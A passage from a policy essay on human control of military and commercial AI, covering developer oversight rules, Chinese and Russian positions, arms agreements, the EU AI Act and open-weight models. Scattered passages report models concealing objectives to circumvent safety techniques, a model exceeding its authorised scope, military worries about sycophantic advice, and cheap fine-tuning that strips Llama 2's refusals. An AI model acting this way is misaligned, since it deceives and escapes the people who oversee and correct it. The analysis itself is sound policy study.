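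The largest developers had published rules on human oversight before NSPM-11. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to undermine appropriate human efforts to oversee and correct AI, and gives this priority over being helpful. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which the company's rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then those from users. It also forbids models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

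Anthropic's usage policy also requires customers to have a qualified person review the model's output in certain high-risk uses, such as legal advice or insurance decisions that affect consumers.

The developers' rules go further than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in one respect. The directive mostly covers what operators can see and do, while the developers' rules also cover whether the model will resist its operators. Developers mostly had their own reasons for writing these rules, so the overlap looks like convergence and would probably exist without any military demand.

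A rule about how a model should behave doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment. OpenAI had such rules in its Model Spec when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

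Commercial customers give developers a steadier incentive. More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts wants to limit what the agent can touch and to undo its mistakes, and it can switch to a rival if it can't. This demand is far larger than the Pentagon's, but it mostly concerns failures that customers can notice, so a model that behaved well for years while concealing a wrong objective would satisfy them.

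Liability has a similar limit. The threat of lawsuits should make a developer careful about an error that costs a customer $10 million, because the developer can be made to pay for it. But if a failure did $2 trillion of damage and the company was worth $500 billion, its owners could lose only a quarter of the total, so they have too little financial reason to prevent such a failure. Anthropic warned that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

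Competition can also push developers to reduce human control over their own work. In Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company believes it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Requiring human approval for each research step would slow this work, as it slows a drone strike, so a developer that fears a faster competitor has much the same reason as an army to drop the requirement. The company is willing to admit embedded outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but it wants any slowdown to apply across the industry.

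Developers sometimes accept delays. Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A company with $130 billion in cash and short-term investments can afford to wait more easily than a start-up.

Developers would probably build the cheap and visible kinds of control without military demand. That demand could add most where ordinary customers ask for too little, especially in protection against a determined enemy. Few businesses would pay to find out whether a hostile state could secretly turn their AI agents against them, but an army has to know. A developer that fixed such a weakness for the army would have little reason to leave it in the version it sells to banks.

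## What control do China, Russia and other military powers demand?

China, Britain, Israel and many other military powers say that people should control military AI, but they want this control for different reasons. A government may want weapons that comply with the law of war, an army that stays loyal, software that works, or equipment that foreigners can't cut off. A developer could meet any one of these demands without doing much to meet the others. Most of the public evidence consists of official statements, and a government can easily promise human control.

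### The party's army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the state. Its highest command body is the Central Military Commission, whose chairman, Xi Jinping, also leads the party. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* argues that unified party leadership requires decisions to be extremely centralised in Xi's hands. The party also supervises commanders through political officers. According to T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army report, these officers serve in army units from company level upwards and share responsibility with the commanders so that operations follow party directives.

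An American general who wants a person in charge of a drone strike usually has in mind a trained officer who understands the battlefield. The Chinese Communist Party also has to ask whether it trusts its own officers. Blasko told a US congressional commission that the PLA had for years doubted, in its general appraisals of itself, that it could win a modern war. More recently, it had also questioned whether some of its leaders could command in combat and whether the army was loyal to the party.

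In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. By August only two of the Central Military Commission's seven members remained, according to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). One was Xi Jinping, who is not a soldier, and the other had spent his career in discipline inspection. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) lists corruption and endangering the party's absolute control over the army among the official reasons for the purges. Outside analysts disagree about whether Xi acted mainly for military or political reasons.

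The analyst Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that making political commissars equal to commanders may hinder rapid decisions with AI. If two people must approve a drone attack, the target has more time to escape. The party could drop the requirement for a second approval, accept the delay, or have its limits written into the software beforehand.

### Two meanings of "controllable"

Chinese leaders use "controllable" in two senses that are easy to confuse in English translation. In April 2025 Xi told the party's Politburo that China needed an "autonomously controllable" system of AI chips and basic software, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Later in the speech he called for the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI.

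"Autonomously" in the earlier phrase describes China, not the machine. Xi wanted technology that China could make and maintain even if foreign supplies stopped. He spoke of safety and controllability when discussing risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which have more to do with people's control over the AI itself.

A Chinese supplier could truthfully advertise a drone as "controllable" in the sense that it doesn't depend on foreign technology, even if nobody could call it back. A drone with Chinese chips, Chinese software and no radio link would fit that description. Adding an abort button would put a drone under human control, but the drone would still be vulnerable to American export rules if it used an American processor.

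China's demand for independence resembles the White House's ban on companies that can disable military AI, but China is worried about a foreign government, whereas the White House is worried about its own suppliers. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records in 2025 and reported that Beijing calls this independence "algorithmic sovereignty". A dozen PLA tenders that year indicated use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

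The PLA has been less strict about chips. Over two years, researchers at the PLA's defence technology university and other military-linked universities filed 35 patent applications citing Nvidia's A100 chip and 15 citing Huawei's Chinese alternative. The United States banned exports of the A100 to China in 2022, but Reuters could not tell whether the researchers had bought theirs before the ban. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the defence technology university, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected AI research there "to some degree".

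The PLA may be shifting toward Chinese hardware. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this, and such claims deserve some caution. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that Shanxi 100 Trust, a contractor that advertised its reliance on Chinese components, received a one-year ban from military procurement in February 2026 for submitting falsified bidding materials. On this evidence, the PLA wants independence from foreign suppliers but will still use American chips when they are better and it can get them.

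### What China would ban

China's official position on human control is fairly demanding at first sight. In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that weapons must be under human control, that countries must try to ensure people can suspend them at any time, and that humans are ultimately responsible for them.

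A working paper that the People's Republic of China (2022) submitted to the UN talks went into more detail. It divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

- it carries enough explosive or other means to kill
- no human intervenes in or controls it at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
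- it learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected

China suggests that countries consider a treaty against weapons that have all five characteristics. It considers highly autonomous weapons acceptable as long as they are always under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the law of war.

Suppose a drone finds and attacks trucks along a road by itself, and jamming prevents anyone from recalling it. The drone is lethal, unsupervised and unstoppable. But it attacks only trucks and does not learn in flight, so it lacks two of the five characteristics and the ban would not cover it. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, because a machine that kills regardless of its target is as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, so China would give up almost nothing under the proposed ban.

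The truck-hunting drone isn't "acceptable" either, since nobody can suspend it. China doesn't say what should happen to weapons that fit neither category, and it leaves each country to choose its own measures. If the PLA applied the "acceptable" standard to all its weapons, it would be stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which does not require that an operator be able to stop every attack. No public Chinese rule requires the PLA to do so. Mishra and colleagues found in late 2025 that China, unlike the United States, Britain and India, had not formalised principles for military AI within its own system.

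The last characteristic, unexpected learning, comes closer than anything else in these military standards to the worry that very advanced AI may develop abilities its makers don't understand. But China would ban a system that learns in unexpected ways only if it also had the other four characteristics. A system that learned this way but still had an off switch would not meet the definition.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published an arms control white paper in November 2025 which says that all relevant weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This could refer to a software fault, a hijacked drone, or an officer who uses a drone without orders. All three threaten the Communist Party's command, whether or not any civilians die. The white paper also says that military AI must comply with the law of war, so loyalty is not China's only stated aim, but the reason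 it gives for human control fits a government that cares a great deal about who gives the orders.

### Software in place of officers

A leader who distrusts his officers might hope that AI will let him depend on them less. FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, reported that China had turned to AI as a substitute for combat experience, using wargames, predictive models and algorithmic war planning.

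The best evidence of what the PLA wants to buy is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for software to support decisions, for instance by forecasting political unrest, allocating resources or tracking ships. Most armed forces want such software, but Probasco and her colleagues argue that it is particularly important to the PLA, which sees it as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps.

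One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It would let a distant headquarters direct drones that would otherwise need several local commanders. A person would still be in control, but a colonel near the fighting would decide much less. This might be the main attraction for the party, because human control would move up the chain of command, away from the officers the party distrusts.

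By contrast, some articles in the PLA Daily, the army newspaper and official paper of the Central Military Commission, explicitly give a human commander final authority over AI. Lim searched more than 145,000 of the paper's articles and found that the number doing so rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. One argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. The number of articles about AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share that made this point went from just under 5 to about 6 per cent. The editors have kept repeating the promise as AI has spread, but they don't seem much more insistent on it.

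Lim's counts depend on keywords, and the newspaper prints nothing without official approval. The counts are good evidence of the PLA's public line, but not of what its officers believe. As Lim points out, arguing that commanders are indispensable also protects their standing.

Lim thinks the newspaper's line conflicts with the idea of replacing weak officers with software, but the conflict may be smaller than he suggests, because software can draw up a plan for a commander to sign. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. If it is true, the commander keeps his authority but can't check more than a handful of the scenarios behind the recommendation. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may also find it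 safer to accept the plan.

Lim's stronger objection is that the purges, which were meant to make the army more reliable, give officers a reason to lie. Their false reports then reach software that was meant to make up for the officers' shortcomings. Suppose a brigade has 100 drones, of which 60 can fly, and its frightened commander reports 95. Planning software that relies on his report may give missions to 35 drones that can't take off. The danger is greatest in software that uses people's reports about readiness, supplies or training. A program that looks for submarines in sonar data barely uses such reports, so it is much less exposed. The PLA Daily often discusses both bad data and false reporting, but Lim found no article that connected the pressure of the purges to the quality of the army's AI.

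In June 2026 the newspaper warned of a similar failure in the AI itself, according to Liu, in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, which the newspaper said would damage command decisions and make miscalculation more likely. A stop button doesn't help, because a commander who is pleased with the model's advice sees no reason to stop it. The remedy is to train the model differently, which is a matter of steerability. The PLA therefore has a military reason to want progress on a problem that also troubles commercial developers, although a newspaper warning is much weaker than a contract requirement.

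### Russia

Russia has argued at the UN that the existing law of war is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control, a position that would allow almost any weapon Russia might want to build.

Russia seems to keep pilots in control of its drones in Ukraine where that works and to automate where it doesn't, much as Ukraine does. Russia has worked on machine vision, but it has also scaled up fibre-optic drones, which keep a pilot in control, and its drone command reportedly became faster through better organisation. This is consistent with a demand for weapons that work, and there is little sign of a separate commitment to oversight.

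Russia's approach to general-purpose AI is very different from China's. Its military currently depends on open-weight civilian models from other countries, according to *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), which cites a CSIS study of Russian command. The military has absorbed American, Chinese and European advances without paying to develop the underlying models.

This dependence is less risky than it sounds, at least until developers stop releasing new models, because no developer can remotely disable a copy that the Russian army runs on its own computers. But it also leaves Russia with almost no influence over how developers build those models. The army can modify its own copy, but because it downloads the models for free, developers have no commercial reason to build in anything it wants.

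### Britain

British policy combines the two rival standards in the international debate. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight" of AI. The ministry's broader policy refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". This wording includes the strict phrase that campaigners prefer but lets the ministry decide what it requires in each setting, much as the Pentagon can.

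This wording doesn't settle whether AI may select targets. It could let a drone choose which trucks to strike on one road but require a person to approve every strike on another. A British government could probably let AI select targets without changing the policy's wording. Finding out how much control Britain demands requires looking at its rules for particular weapons.

British policy prioritises responsible and lawful use, and a British minister has less reason than Xi to suspect his officers of disloyalty. Britain is also close to a war where AI-guided weapons are used daily. Küsters and Conradie report that in March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced an AI defence centre with British support and confirmed that Ukraine was training targeting models on real battlefield data. If those models work well, Britain may face the question fairly soon.

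### Israel, India, France and Australia

The table compares four other military powers. The entries for Israel and Australia describe practice as well as policy, while those for India and France are based on declarations.

| State | Stated standard | Binding force | Known practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | People approve each target; AI should "aid human analysis, not to replace it" | Military directives and the law of war | AI has proposed targets in Gaza on a large scale; accounts of how carefully people reviewed them conflict |
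| India | A 2024 framework for trustworthy AI, with principles similar to the American and British ones | A government framework | Little public evidence |
| France | No fully autonomous lethal weapons; a responsible chain of command | The ethics committee's opinion is advice, and France's statement to the UN is not a law | Little public evidence |
| Australia | AI must be lawful, fit stated values and have proportionate controls | Defence policy of March 2026, plus a treaty duty to review new weapons | No published operational standard; commanders may work to an ally's standard |

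Australia has stated a principle, but its doctrine doesn't say how the law applies when an ally's AI recommends a strike. The Cove's article describes an officer who has 90 seconds to authorise such a strike, with 30 of those seconds set aside for the legal adviser. The officer has to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. The article proposes simple drills to fill the gap. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the model's name, its confidence score and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each before deciding.

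These drills would cost little but would increase real control only slightly. A commander who hears that the model is 94 per cent confident still can't tell whether it has mistaken a school bus for a troop carrier. A separate proposal would have the legal adviser ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. That would add more control, provided that such evidence exists and someone can find it within the 90 seconds.

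### Why the standards sound alike

Official standards in all these countries mention responsibility, reliability or human control. Mishra and colleagues compared American, British, Indian and Chinese principles and concluded that the thin agreement among them "obscures more than it reveals", because the four states will probably apply the same words quite differently.

China seems to have developed its demand for human control independently of the United States. The party insisted on commanding the army long before military AI existed, and it would still want to prevent unauthorised attacks if the Pentagon abolished its directive. France also had its own constitutional and ethical reasons for demanding control. Israel and India may have reached similar principles independently, since every army has some reason to want weapons that work and commanders who are accountable for them, but there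 is too little public evidence to tell.

There is stronger evidence of diffusion among American allies. NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which closely resembles the phrase the Pentagon had used since 2012. According to The Cove, Australian commanders deployed with allies follow whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool. If the United States changed an interface to require one confirmation instead of two, Australian practice could change that day without any decision in Canberra. As with the F-16, a country gets the feature because it comes with the product.

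### Do America's rivals disregard human oversight?

The White House memorandum of June 2026 criticises America's competitors for disregarding human oversight. Several American sources describe Chinese work on systems that need less of it. Cheung (2025) told a US congressional commission that China's drone swarms and other autonomous systems "reduce reliance on human oversight", which might give it an advantage in fast-moving conflicts. According to the summary in CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, an article in The Diplomat examines PLA-linked research on lethal drone swarms that could fight in cities with minimal human oversight, particularly in a war over Taiwan. Reuters found about two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention.

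This is good evidence that China wants more autonomy in its weapons, but the United States wants that too. The Pentagon aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025, and its targeting doctrine says the military may have to adopt completely autonomous systems. Research and patents also don't show what the PLA has deployed or what orders its operators have.

Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found concern locating, identifying and tracking targets, and they found no request for a major weapons system. This is weak evidence of restraint. They had no access to classified documents and largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for a later study, so the most alarming systems are the least likely to appear in their collection.

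A fairer criticism is that China's promises are much harder to check. The Pentagon has a published directive that names the officials who must review certain weapons, and outsiders can complain when it grants a waiver. China has published general commitments but no comparable procedure. Küsters and Conradie discuss the broader worry that the West's adversaries operate under no comparable obligations. Legally, that is not quite right, because China and Russia have both ratified the treaty protocol that obliges Australia to review its new weapons, while the United States has not. But their legal duty offers little reassurance without some sign that they carry it out.

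The American claim is plausible for Russia, whose stated position commits it to very little, but overstated for China. The Chinese Communist Party cares intensely about control, but mainly its own, and it might well let a drone choose its targets on a mission that headquarters had chosen. If the claim is wrong, it could itself push the American and Chinese militaries to drop human approval, because Chinese planners can read American doctrine and Americans can read Chinese patents.

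## Would the requirements spread to developers in other countries?

A developer has little reason to follow a foreign rule unless it wants something from the state that made the rule. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of military AI from nine countries, only three of which (the United States, Turkey and Estonia) belong to NATO. The Estonian company in these examples, which makes robotic ground vehicles, might change a design to win American orders. The Iranian drone makers can't sell to the Pentagon, so a requirement would have to reach them some other way.

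### Alliances

NATO seems to have taken some of its language on control directly from the Pentagon. Its 2021 principles repeat the phrase about levels of judgment. They also repeat the Pentagon's principle of governable AI in nearly the same words, including the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves. But neither text includes a test, so an Estonian manufacturer could claim to comply without changing anything.

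A technical standard can affect a product more directly. NATO's STANAG 4586 sets out how one ally's control station can receive pictures from another ally's drone, point its camera, or fly it. If NATO added an abort message that every armed drone had to obey, a company hoping to sell to several members would have a good reason to support it, even if its own government had never asked for it. But each member decides whether to adopt a standard, and STANAG 4586 covers only what passes between the station and the drone.

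### Arms sales

Countries that buy American weapons must agree to use them only for permitted purposes, such as self-defence, and not to pass them on without American consent. These conditions don't require buyers to adopt the American standard of human judgment, or to apply it to weapons that their own companies make.

An exporter could build a condition into the weapon, for instance by selling a drone that won't take off until someone has set time and area limits. But the buyer's engineers would then have the drone and plenty of time to remove the lock. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution made the two countries enemies. Washington cut off spare parts, which grounded many of the aircraft, but it couldn't ground the rest, and some flew for decades.

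Even if a control is left intact, it may work less well for the buyer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that targeting AI validated only in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics or East Asia. A European army's test of how reliably its operators catch the software's mistakes would be weak evidence of how well operators would do in a jungle, where the software might make different mistakes.

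Exports can also spread autonomous weapons with little human control. In the 1990s Israel sold China the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them by itself. China reportedly reverse-engineered its own version, according to Scharre's *Army of None*. In 2004 and 2005 the United States pressed Israel hard not to upgrade the Harpies it had sold. So a state can influence a foreign weapons maker when the maker's government depends on that state, as Israel's depended on the United States. The United States used this influence to limit what China received, and could in principle use it to demand an abort link.

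### Agreements between governments

Governments have issued many statements on military AI since 2023. The table shows the main ones, none of which requires developers to build anything.

| Agreement | Who joined | Who stayed out or objected | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | The United States and nearly 60 states in all | China and Russia | None |
| Call to Action, The Hague (2023) | More than 50 states, including the United States and China | Russia | None |
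| Blueprint for Action, Seoul (2024) | More than 60 states, including the United States | China | None |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | The United States and China | – | None |
| UN resolution 80/23 on AI and nuclear weapons (2025) | A majority of the General Assembly | Every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained | None |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña (2026) | 45 states | The United States and China | None |
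| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | 128 states, by consensus | The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules | Sets up talks; the legal force of any result is undecided |

The United States launched the Political Declaration, which asks states to build in safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This repeats the Pentagon's language, and governments well beyond NATO have now endorsed it. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left that out.

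The Netherlands and South Korea started the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that produced the Hague, Seoul and A Coruña documents. According to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Seoul document included meaningful human control. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that the A Coruña document affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command, but that it asks states to share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security".

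Support for the summits has fallen. Only 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña endorsed the document when the meeting closed in February 2026. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, counted 40 three weeks later, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45. The 45 include Britain, France, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine, all of which make military drones. If those five governments wrote the principles into their contracts, the effect on manufacturers could be considerable, although they could have done so without a summit.

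RSIS partly blames the fall on lost momentum after the organisers postponed the meeting, and on worsening US relations with both China and Europe. If that is right, states' support for these documents depends on diplomacy as well as on their views on human control, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many armies would buy an uncontrollable weapon.

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which passed resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The second called for three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026. General Assembly resolutions involve states that never attended a summit, but they aren't binding, even on the states that vote for them.

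### Nuclear weapons, Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, neither the US nor China voted for the UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. A commission set up through the REAIM process had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the A Coruña document omitted it. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states don't want anyone to impose conditions on how they use their arsenals.

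So a state may adopt human control as its own policy and still refuse to make it an obligation to other states. In the Biden–Xi statement, the two countries seem to have reached the same position independently, since each leader already had good reason to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself. The statement would also affect few developers, because states don't buy their nuclear command systems from one another.

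After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the two countries agreed to talks that could be more useful. The United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. If a software fault caused an American drone to fire on a Chinese ship, the channel could help Washington explain the mistake before Beijing responded. Neither government has announced that the dialogue will set requirements for developers, but regular meetings would at least give engineers on each side a way to learn what the other tests for.

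### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could bind the states that joined it, and those states could bind their manufacturers. The obvious forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons before the convention's review conference in November 2026, but had not settled whether the instrument would be legally binding.

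Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference, which ended on 21 November, start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The proposal failed because the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings early in the week (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

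The parties agreed that the experts should spend two years developing an instrument and then recommend its legal form. A binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The experts now have to draft something, which goes further than another round of discussion. But in 2028 the same states will be able to block a binding text in the same way.

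Most states want to go further. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Its position is surprising because it is automating its drones as fast as it can. Ukraine may expect a protocol to permit the drones it uses, or it may see little risk in supporting a rule that Russia will block.

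Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as campaigners against land mines did in the 1990s, but it would bind only the states that joined. An Austrian or Brazilian manufacturer might have to add an abort link, while American, Russian and Israeli companies would not. The treaty could still affect a company that wanted to sell in those countries that joined, such as Austria or Brazil.

### Access to the European market

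The European Union can influence foreign companies without their governments' consent by requiring anyone who sells a product in Europe to meet its rules. Some companies will then sell the same product everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, examined how likely this was for the AI Act, then still a proposal. They distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which companies change what they sell outside Europe, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law.

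The *de facto* effect requires that European rules be stricter than those elsewhere and that the European market be too valuable to leave. It also depends on whether a company saves money by making one version for all markets. Siegmann and Anderljung stress early forking, where complying means changing something early in development, such as the way a model learns. A company that made a separate version for Europe would have to maintain two products from that point on. But if complying means adding a notice to a chatbot, the company can show the notice only to users with European internet addresses.

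Their best example was medical devices. Much of the cost of developing a device goes on studies proving it safe and effective, so developing a second version could mean paying for those studies twice. They thought the effect was also likely for software that hires, dismisses or assigns work to people. They expected less effect on credit scoring and many government uses, because the suppliers are mostly national or regional.

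Human oversight may be less likely to spread than some other requirements. In their summary, Siegmann and Anderljung list risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as the requirements most likely to spread, but not human oversight. Developers usually add a stop button late in development, so a company can leave it out of the American version at little cost. But keeping it may also cost so little that companies don't remove it.

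The adopted Act deals with human oversight in Article 14. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
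- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

This is more specific than most military standards. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to let a recruiter put a rejected applicant back on the list, and also help the recruiter see when the ranking had gone wrong. Patriot's operators needed similar help recognizing their system's errors in 2003.

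Article 14 has not yet taken effect. It was due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Companies can therefore put off complying, and some may hope for another delay.

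When the duties do apply, the financial pressure could be far greater than the Pentagon's as a buyer of AI. The maximum fine for breaking them is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $35 billion, 3 per cent is about $1 billion, while the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company can usually avoid a fine by complying, which is what the fines are meant to achieve.

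However, the Act excludes AI that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 doesn't require a stop button on a targeting drone. If a company sells the same product to an army and to hospitals, the hospital version has to comply, and the army may get the feature too. Civilian regulation would then improve a military product, which is the reverse of what the optimists predict.

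### Locks for a rival's weapons

A state might also help a rival control its weapons, because an accident with them could kill the helping state's own people. For decades, the United States has considered sharing permissive action links with rivals. These are coded locks built into nuclear weapons. A locked weapon won't arm until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable themselves after too many wrong attempts.

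The locks began as a way to control allies. By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on aircraft that allied pilots would fly, with little except American guards to stop an ally from taking one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons assigned to NATO. His officials also wanted the Soviet Union to control its weapons better. That December John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the general idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear of it. The Soviet Union later built its own locks, but it also had reasons to fear disobedient officers and might have built them anyway.

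The United States secretly helped France with its nuclear weapons from the 1970s, and helped Russia guard and move its weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the 1990s Chinese scientists showed interest in the locks, but the United States did not provide them. After 2001 it spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal but withheld the locks, The New York Times reported in 2007.

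The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions of this kind in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. McNaughton could pass on the idea of a lock in a speech, but a sophisticated lock also depends on know-how that engineers can't easily write down, so the two sides' experts would have to work together closely. That requires trust, because the experts might reveal how their weapons work.

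The receiving state may also distrust controls built by another country. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden "kill switch", according to the same New York Times report. Even if they badly wanted locks, they could refuse American ones, because a device that can stop a weapon is an obvious place for an enemy to hide such a switch. European owners of the F-35 had the same fear, and so did the White House when it banned AI companies from disabling military systems.

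A country may also hesitate to share its control methods because control makes a weapon more useful. A general who trusts the locks on nuclear weapons can move them closer to the front. A method that reliably trains drones to ignore ambulances might also train them to ignore decoys, so the Pentagon would probably not want to give it to China. The Pentagon has less to lose by sharing a way to test whether an AI agent obeys an order to stop.

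For AI, then, published ideas and tests are probably more likely to spread between rivals than finished products are. Chinese engineers could write their own version of an American test, run it on their own computers, and decide for themselves whether it was any good, but they would have no reason to install American monitoring software in a Chinese command post.

### Models that anyone can download

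An open-weight model can spread its developer's work to other countries without any agreement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list both Defense Llama, an American military system, and ChatBIT, which Chinese military researchers developed. Both are based on Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta released for anyone to download. The Chinese researchers built ChatBIT even though Meta's licence prohibited military use at the time.

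Training did not protect Llama's limits much better. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) that they had removed most of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests for less than $200. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on new examples. Developers have looked for limits that are harder to remove, but a user who has the whole model can keep trying to remove them in private, and the developer can't take the model back.

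Being able to modify an open model defeats a requirement only if the user wants to remove it. If an American developer trains an open model to follow instructions precisely and to ask for confirmation before deleting files, a foreign army would probably keep the instruction-following because it makes the model more useful. It might keep the confirmation step in an office but remove it from a system that has to react within a second. Open models therefore spread control much as the F-16 spread its design, but they are a poor way to impose control on an army that finds it a nuisance.

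Much of what an army means by control also lies outside the model. Logs, permissions and abort buttons are usually part of the surrounding software, which the army or its contractor writes. Chinese researchers who download Llama don't get these controls with it, but they can still add their own, even if they remove Llama's refusals.

### Which developers have moved?

European regulation is the most likely to have influenced foreign developers of general-purpose AI. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. It asks developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk that people could lose control of them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

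It is harder to show that the code changed what these companies build. Two months later, Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to cover models that resist shutdown, which may have been a response to the code. But Google had already been working on the problem, and other American developers had published safety frameworks without any European requirement. If Europe withdrew the code, these companies would probably keep most of this work, though they might disclose less of it.

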